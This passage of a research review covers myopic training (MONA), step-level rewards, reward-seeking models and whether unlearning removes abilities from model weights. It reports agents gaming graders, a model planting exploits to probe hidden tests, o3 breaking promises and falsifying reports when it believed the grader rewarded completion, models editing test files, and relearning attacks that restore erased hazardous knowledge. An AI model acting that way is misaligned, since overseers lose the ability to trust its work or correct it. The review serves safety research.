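A short horizon stops preventing misbehaviour if the approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers tried to automate the approval by having a frozen copy of the model make a decision from the agent's summary, then using the score for that decision as the approval for the summary. The horizon was still one step, but nationality began to affect the decisions again because the agent had learned to write summaries that steered the frozen model.

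In the example with the tests, suppose the overseer could predict the code's score perfectly and gave that score as its approval. In the first step, thorough tests would then earn 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 and trivial tests 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9. These are the same totals as in ordinary training, so myopic training would also favour the trivial tests.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval equals the future reward the best possible policy would earn, MONA finds a policy that maximises total reward. They offer this as evidence that the method can perform well. But if the reward is flawed, that policy may be a hack. MONA is therefore safer only when the overseer's approval differs from the flawed reward in ways that discourage hacks, such as by giving no credit for a strategy the overseer wouldn't endorse.

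They list six ways to compute the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| What the overseer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Favours only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next | Gives no credit for good ideas that the overseer doesn't understand |
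| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a hack and report only that the reward will be high |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the score | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards hacks that work in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | Works exactly like ordinary reinforcement learning |

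The main experiments used the second method, and the failed loan experiment resembled the fourth. MONA also rules out step scores that developers estimate by running the task to the end many times, because those scores depend on the outcomes that MONA is meant to keep out.

### What a short horizon costs and what it misses

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the test-writing task, the agent could wait until the second step and write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. That action scores well by itself, so only a better judge would discourage it. Farquhar and colleagues consider single-step hacks easier to detect, but this depends on the size of a step. If one step covers an hour of work, the agent can carry out an entire scheme within it. They advise making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

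MONA also reduces performance somewhat. An agent like AlphaGo would struggle to learn its famous move under MONA, because human overseers wouldn't have approved it. But if the approval equals the future reward an expert would go on to earn, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, assuming training works perfectly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also notes the loss of performance and warns that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval, though it says myopic training should leave much less room for reward hacking.

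The approval in the toy world came from a perfect solution to the task, which no real overseer has. Heath replaced that solution with a learned overseer made of two simple classifiers. One estimated the chance of intended behaviour, the other estimated the chance of hacking, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

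This result is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few opportunities to hack. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They advise developers to improve monitoring first, because people can still detect and fix most reward hacking before it does serious harm. They make an exception where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

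That advice dates from 2025, and agents have since become more capable of multi-step hacks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. Such an exploit gains the model little until it uses the information in a later submission. METR caught it, so the case for relying on monitoring still holds here, but multi-step hacks now occur outside toy worlds.

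### Rewards for safe actions

Other researchers have added safety rewards for individual actions without shortening the credit horizon. *SafeSearch* (2025) trains language models that search the web before answering, using one reward that depends on whether the final answer is safe and another that depends on whether each search query is safe. It also trains a version without the query reward, which allows a direct comparison between judging only the output and judging the steps as well. In a published example, the agent trained without the query reward sent an unsafe query and then gave a harmful answer, while the agent trained with both rewards sent a safe query and gave a helpful answer.

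A judge can recognise an unsafe query without knowing what comes next, so the example supports step-level rewards for actions that are bad in themselves. It doesn't show whether those rewards would also work against a series of queries that each look harmless.

A judge who sees the whole trajectory can in principle recognise such a sequence, but a single score for the trajectory may not show when things went wrong. For example, one agent might refuse a harmful task immediately, while another refuses only after sending three harmful messages, yet both trajectories end with a refusal. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) compares two ways to train a 7-billion-parameter agent on judgments of whole trajectories. One gives each trajectory a score, and the other asks a judge which of two trajectories is safer. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, the agent trained on comparisons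 refused 87% of the time and the one trained on scores 79%. When they didn't refuse, the agent trained on comparisons had a harm score of 0.52 and the other had 0.61.

The paper attributes the gap to timing, since a comparison can favour the agent that refuses earlier. Neither version rewards individual actions, so the experiment doesn't compare step-level with trajectory-level rewards, but it does suggest that a judge of whole trajectories should consider the order of events. *RUBAS* (2026) does this with a checklist of yes-or-no questions about an agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gives them, its final response and its helpfulness. One question might be whether the agent took actions in a required order. The checklist covers the whole trajectory but still inspects the steps, so it provides a process-level signal.

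More detailed feedback doesn't help much if it relies on the same flawed measure. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares two rewards for a coding model. One is given only if the program passes every test, and the other increases with each test passed. Reward hacking began slightly later with partial credit, but the delay wasn't statistically significant, and the models ended up hacking about equally often. Partial credit raises the average reward, so the first hacks exceed it by less and get less reinforcement. Both rewards depend only on the finished program, so the result isn't evidence against judging an agent's actions.

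### When the agent learns to please the judge

A judge of individual actions is also something an agent can exploit. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers, a task that can take more than 60 turns. They compared a reward for the finished edit with the same reward plus a language model's score for each turn. For turn t of attempt i, the training signal was

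A_{i,t} = A_i^out + λ A_{i,t}^proc.

A_i^out is the GRPO advantage for the finished edit, which is the same for every turn. A_{i,t}^proc compares this turn's score with the scores for the same turn in the other attempts. λ sets how much the turn scores matter.

At first, the turn scores improved the agent's tool use and encouraged it to look at the footage. With λ fixed at 0.5, however, the agent increasingly reasoned for too long and made redundant tool calls. Its turn scores kept rising while it completed fewer tasks and produced worse edits. By the end, it did worse on three of the four kinds of task than the agent trained only on finished edits.

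This looks like single-step reward hacking. The turn-level part of the signal gave each turn credit only for its own score, so it already had a horizon of one turn, but the agent still collected approval for useless actions.

Zhao and colleagues got the best results by holding λ at 0.5 for the first 20 of 50 updates, then lowering it to zero over the next ten. The average score across tasks was 0.284 before training, 0.413 with the reward for finished edits alone and 0.447 with the temporary turn scores. On the longest kind of task, the temporary scores raised the average from 0.201 to 0.293. This compares the two signals directly, but it measures editing quality. For a safety reward, phasing out the judge could be risky, because the last stage of training would again reward any misbehaviour that improves the final result.

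Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a more general form of the problem, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because the model then acts like a well-behaved one.

To separate the two, the researchers changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only each party's preferences, not how AI models behave, so the models couldn't copy an example.

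They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool. Breaking the promise was the way to finish the task. They repeated the test with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
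|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted than the early version's did. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports. In tests of coding style, the grader's influence also generally grew between the two versions. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, their effect on the model's behaviour changed comparatively little. So the late version hadn't simply become more responsive to every authority it read about.

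Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks using only the test results. Both had learned to edit the test files. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than one cheat.

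The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers didn't train a matching model with step-level rewards, so their results don't show that judging each action would have prevented the problem. Judging each action might give a reward-seeking agent another grader to satisfy. Højmark and colleagues suspect that when developers train a reward-seeking model to stop misbehaving, it may learn only what the grader rewards in that setting and keep its underlying preferences.

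## Does either signal remove the ability from the weights?

Training can change everything a model does on the tested inputs and still leave the ability in its weights. In a simplified example, suppose a million weights encode a model's knowledge of Korean, and one other weight controls how much that knowledge affects the output. Training could stop the model writing Korean by changing the million weights or by setting the single weight to zero, and the outputs would be the same at every token. Real networks don't separate knowledge from its use so cleanly, but nothing in the training signal favours the more thorough change. Once the outputs are right, the loss is low and the weights stop changing. This is true of both outcome-level and process-level signals, because both depend on what the model produces.

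Researchers can check for leftover ability with a relearning test, in which they briefly train the treated model on the unwanted behaviour, or on related data, and measure how quickly the behaviour returns. In the example, a model with the single weight at zero would recover its Korean almost at once, while a model that had never seen Korean would have to learn it from the beginning. Any capable network learns something from new examples, so fast recovery is evidence of leftover ability only if a model that never had the ability would learn more slowly.

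### Bringing erased images back

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) erased ten kinds of object and five artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and, separately, with UCE. They then tried to restore these concepts by briefly training the edited models in two ways. One was DreamBooth, which people normally use to teach an image model a new subject, such as their dog, from a few pictures. The other reversed ESD's objective, so that training pushed noise predictions towards the erased concept instead of away from it. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the objects.

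| Erasure method | Before erasure | After erasure | After reversed ESD training | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

With the cassette player as the test concept, each kind of training took less than seven minutes on one graphics card. The classifier had recognised a cassette player in only 6.75% of the original model's pictures, so this timing is a poor guide to how fast a well-learned concept returns.

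The study has no control model that never learned the concepts. This matters most for DreamBooth, whose purpose is to add subjects a model doesn't know. The results for styles suggest that the models learned some of what they produced from DreamBooth. The score for similarity to Caravaggio's style was 0.226 before erasure and 0.971 after ESD followed by DreamBooth. A score so far above the original probably reflects the example pictures more than recovered knowledge. DreamBooth could also make a concept appear in fewer pictures. After UCE, the classifier still recognised golf balls in 68.5% of pictures, and DreamBooth reduced this to 15%.

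Reversed ESD training is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't make clear whether the original model or the edited one supplies the targets. If the original does, the edited model may be copying the concept from a model that still has it.

### Looking for the starting noise

In the earlier *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) looked for leftover ability without further training. They used inversion, which searches for starting noise that the model would turn into a given picture. They reasoned that if a model has forgotten churches, no likely starting noise should lead to a good picture of a church. They tested nine erasure methods on six concepts, though not every method on every concept, and included the unedited model for comparison.

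The quality of the rebuilt picture is its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, and they counted 25 or more as high quality. To judge whether the starting noise was likely, they calculated a relative distance,

d = EMD(E, N) / EMD(R, N).

E, R and N are distributions of likelihood scores. E is for noise recovered from pictures of the erased concept, R is for noise recovered from ordinary photographs, and N is for random noise. The Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. A value near 1 means the noise recovered from pictures of the concept is about as typical as the noise recovered from ordinary photographs, while a high value would suggest forgetting.

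| Concept | Relative distance, after ESD | Relative distance, unedited | PSNR, after ESD | PSNR, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 1.45 | 1.37 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| Church | 2.00 | 2.06 | 28.8 | 28.7 |
| Parachute | 2.43 | 2.17 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Tench (a fish) | 0.42 | 0.52 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Garbage truck | 1.86 | 1.98 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| Van Gogh | 1.77 | 1.76 | 27.3 | 27.6 |

ESD barely changed either measure. The distance varies much more between concepts than between the two models, so it seems to depend mainly on what the pictures look like. The researchers also found at least ten well-separated starting noises for each picture they examined in more detail, so blocking one would leave others that lead to the same picture.

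But a test that barely distinguishes an erased model from the original might not distinguish either one from a model that never learned the concept. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and had a model with churches erased rebuild the scrambled picture from starting noise. After they put the squares back in order, the result's CLIP similarity to the word "church" was only 10% below the original picture's. The rebuilt picture was poor, at 15 decibels, and its starting noise was less likely than that of the intact church. Still, inversion can evidently recover a rough version of a picture unlike anything the model normally draws. As in the completion test, much of the information may come from the supplied picture.

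Image classifiers take less compute to retrain than image generators, so it is easier to include a control model retrained without the unwanted class. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that a classifier can score 0% on a class it has supposedly forgotten and still have its ability to recognise that class fully restored. The restoration rate was also high for models retrained without the class, because they had inherited general visual features from earlier pretraining. A control that shares its pretraining with the treated model may therefore have much of the ability too.

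Other work judges unlearning mainly by how readily a model relearns what was removed. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), one unlearning method cut typical accuracy on forgotten TinyImageNet classes from 88% to 0%, and relearning raised it to 84%. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes training models so that relearning takes as long as possible. These results are for classifiers, which may relearn to recognise a church more easily than an image generator would relearn to draw one.

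### The same outputs from different starting weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues built a proper control for small language models by training a second model, the oracle, that never learned the ability to be removed. In one experiment, where that ability was Korean, a 100-million-parameter model learned from equal amounts of English and Korean text, and the oracle learned only from the English. In another, where the abilities were multiplication and division, a 300-million-parameter model learned all four arithmetic operations, and the oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

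The researchers then trained the model that had both abilities to copy the oracle's predictions, on wanted and unwanted material alike. The loss was

Σ_t KL(p_oracle(· | z_<t) ‖ p_student(· | z_<t)),

where z_<t is the text before token t. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero only if they are identical. The student therefore had a target for its entire prediction at every token, which is much more detailed than a reward for a finished answer or a score for a passage of reasoning. The loss fell almost to zero. The researchers also trained a second student in the same way, but started it from random weights.

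In the relearning test, both students and the oracle trained on the unwanted material for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates. The comparison used, at each point in training, the learning rate that had restored the most ability. The student that had started with the unwanted ability relearned it quickly, while the student that had started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle.

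The two students had the same teacher, the same loss and nearly the same outputs, so the experiment isolates the effect of starting from weights that already hold the ability. Switching from judging results to judging steps doesn't change the starting weights, because both kinds of training normally start from the model that misbehaves. The experiment shows that even a perfect target at every token can leave the ability in place, but it is only indirect evidence about rewards for results and rewards for steps, because it didn't compare them.

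### Training a fresh network on the outputs

Developers who want to remove an ability rarely have an oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues instead used models in which one of three ordinary unlearning methods had suppressed the ability. Gradient difference makes the unwanted text less likely, maximum entropy pushes the model's predictions on that text towards an even spread over all possible tokens, and Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the network's internal activity towards a random pattern. They then trained a student with random weights to copy each suppressed model, its teacher, in a process called distillation. The students relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as the oracle.

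Distillation removes more of the ability because the student learns from the teacher's predictions and doesn't copy its weights. Maximum-entropy training raised the teacher's loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, about what a model would get by guessing evenly across its vocabulary. The teacher's weights still held enough of the ability for a little training to restore its Korean, but its predictions gave the student almost nothing to learn Korean from. The teacher's loss on English barely changed, from 4.94 to 4.99, so the student could still learn English from it.

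This works only if the teacher keeps the ability out of its outputs. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3% for the maximum-entropy teacher, and the RMU student was less resistant to relearning. After answer-only unlearning, a reasoning model's chain of thought can still contain the removed facts, and a student trained to copy the reasoning could learn them. Lee and colleagues did not test this.

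Training a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried resetting the weights only partly. Their method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), replaces the suppressed model's weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. For example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 combined with a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. The damaged network then learns from the suppressed model's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the wanted material, or until it has gone through the training data once.

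The robustness score is 0 for a model that resists relearning no better than one trained with suppression alone, and 1 for a model that resists it as well as one retrained on filtered data. Suppose that after relearning, a suppressed model gets 80% of the unwanted problems right, a model retrained without them gets 20% and the UNDO model gets 35%. The UNDO model's robustness is then (35 − 80) / (20 − 80) = 0.75.

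Discarding more of the old weights made the model more robust but required more training to repair it. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with compute, and even α = 0.2 helped. For arithmetic, meaningful gains began at about α = 0.55. The scale of the noise mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one could get much of the benefit at little extra cost by suppressing the ability first.

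The results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about two billion parameters. UNDO made hazardous knowledge from the WMDP test harder to relearn, but performance on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average. Some competing methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general performance. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they distilled it on text amounting to only 0.015% of its original pretraining data.

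### Keeping the ability out during pretraining

Later studies found the same advantage for weights that never held the ability. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to keep knowledge of biology out of the final weights. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), reserves some of the network's neurons and attention heads for biology. Text labelled as biology updates only the reserved part, and text labelled as safe trains the rest of the network with the reserved part switched off. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

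They then measured how much biology text a model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model. A model treated with RMU needed 13 million tokens. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and earth science as well needed 92 million, as did the SGTM model. The complete SGTM network had learned biology, but mostly in weights that the researchers then deleted. This suggests that the variable that matters is, more exactly, whether the remaining weights have learned the ability.

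SGTM slowed training on general knowledge by 6%, but it handled mislabelled text better than data filtering did. In a related approach, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) builds a model with removable modules, so one training run can produce several versions that approximate models trained separately on filtered data.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens, rather than whole documents, from the training of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Rathi and Radford found filtering ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method. The filtered models also learned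 to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, so a model doesn't need detailed knowledge of a subject to learn to refuse questions about it.

### Training on internal activations

Some researchers try to remove abilities from existing weights by training on activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes text. These methods, such as RMU, don't require judging the final answer or the written reasoning, but their changes may not last. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared RMU with Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which trains the model's outputs by treating the unwanted text as a rejected response. After relearning on data from the same field, the RMU model's score on the unwanted material recovered to 0.79 and the NPO model's to 0.69. After training on unrelated tasks, RMU was more robust, with lower scores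 of 0.32 to 0.36 compared with 0.53 to 0.70 for NPO.

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) argue that most unlearning is easy to reverse because it damages patterns that many facts share. When they trained a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France, its memory that Madrid is the capital of Spain weakened 84% as much. An attacker who doesn't have the forgotten facts can repair such shared patterns by training the model on other facts.

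Their method, CIR, removes the shared patterns from each update. It finds the average activation and the directions in which activations vary most, then subtracts those parts:

a_pure = a − Σ_k (a · v_k) v_k,

where a is an activation and each v_k is a common direction. If the activation is (5, 0.3) and the first coordinate is the common direction, the update uses only (0, 0.3). CIR does the same to the gradients, which carry the training signal back through the network. The researchers combined it with a loss, called MLP breaking, that makes the outputs of the layers thought to store most facts unlike the original outputs.

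Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested CIR independently and added a refinement, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the common directions from the loss as well. Their theory is that relearning reverses changes along common directions first. The share of a change that T relearning steps undo is approximately

1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is how much activations normally vary in that direction and c is a constant. If cσ²T is 3, relearning undoes 95% of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it undoes only 3%.

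Both research teams made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. The retraining never included the tested facts, which partly makes up for not having a model that never knew them to compare against. The table shows Xiao and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, where guessing would score about 25%.

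| Training | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

RMU and MLP breaking looked successful until relearning restored most of the knowledge. With CIR and MCU together, accuracy stayed fairly close to guessing, and the MMLU score fell by less than a point from 65.1. CIR accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, MCU only lowered RMU's relearned accuracy on the cyber questions from 54.6% to 53.9%. The combination also left a smaller gap than CIR alone on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

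Some of the remaining recovery may come from better guessing. Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the cyber questions on which relearning raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the others.

These models started from weights that held the knowledge and still resisted relearning, so starting from fresh weights may not be the only way to remove it. But the evidence is narrower than for distillation. Lee and colleagues retrained their models directly on the unwanted ability and compared them with an oracle, while these tests measured only whether retraining on some facts would bring back others. Sondej and Yang also used just 144 biology and 203 cyber questions. Their method took less than three seconds per fact on one graphics processor, but they estimate that making a model safe in either field would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts.

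### Abilities and habits

CIR depends on the unwanted material being rare. Details about a particular virus appear in few texts, so the update can still change those details after CIR removes the common patterns. A tendency such as deceptiveness may rely on patterns that appear in many ordinary texts, and CIR would then leave alone the patterns it needs to change. Sondej and Yang leave this problem to future work.

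An agent that cheats by editing tests uses ordinary programming skills, which the developer wants to keep. A student that started from fresh weights and learned those skills from a well-behaved teacher could still edit a test, though it might be less inclined to. To look for a leftover habit, researchers could train the treated agent and an agent with no history of cheating under the same flawed reward, and compare how quickly each begins to cheat. Both would probably cheat eventually, as Baker and colleagues' baseline agent did, so only a difference in speed would point to something left in the weights. None of the relearning studies described here, which tested knowledge, skills and image concepts, made this comparison.
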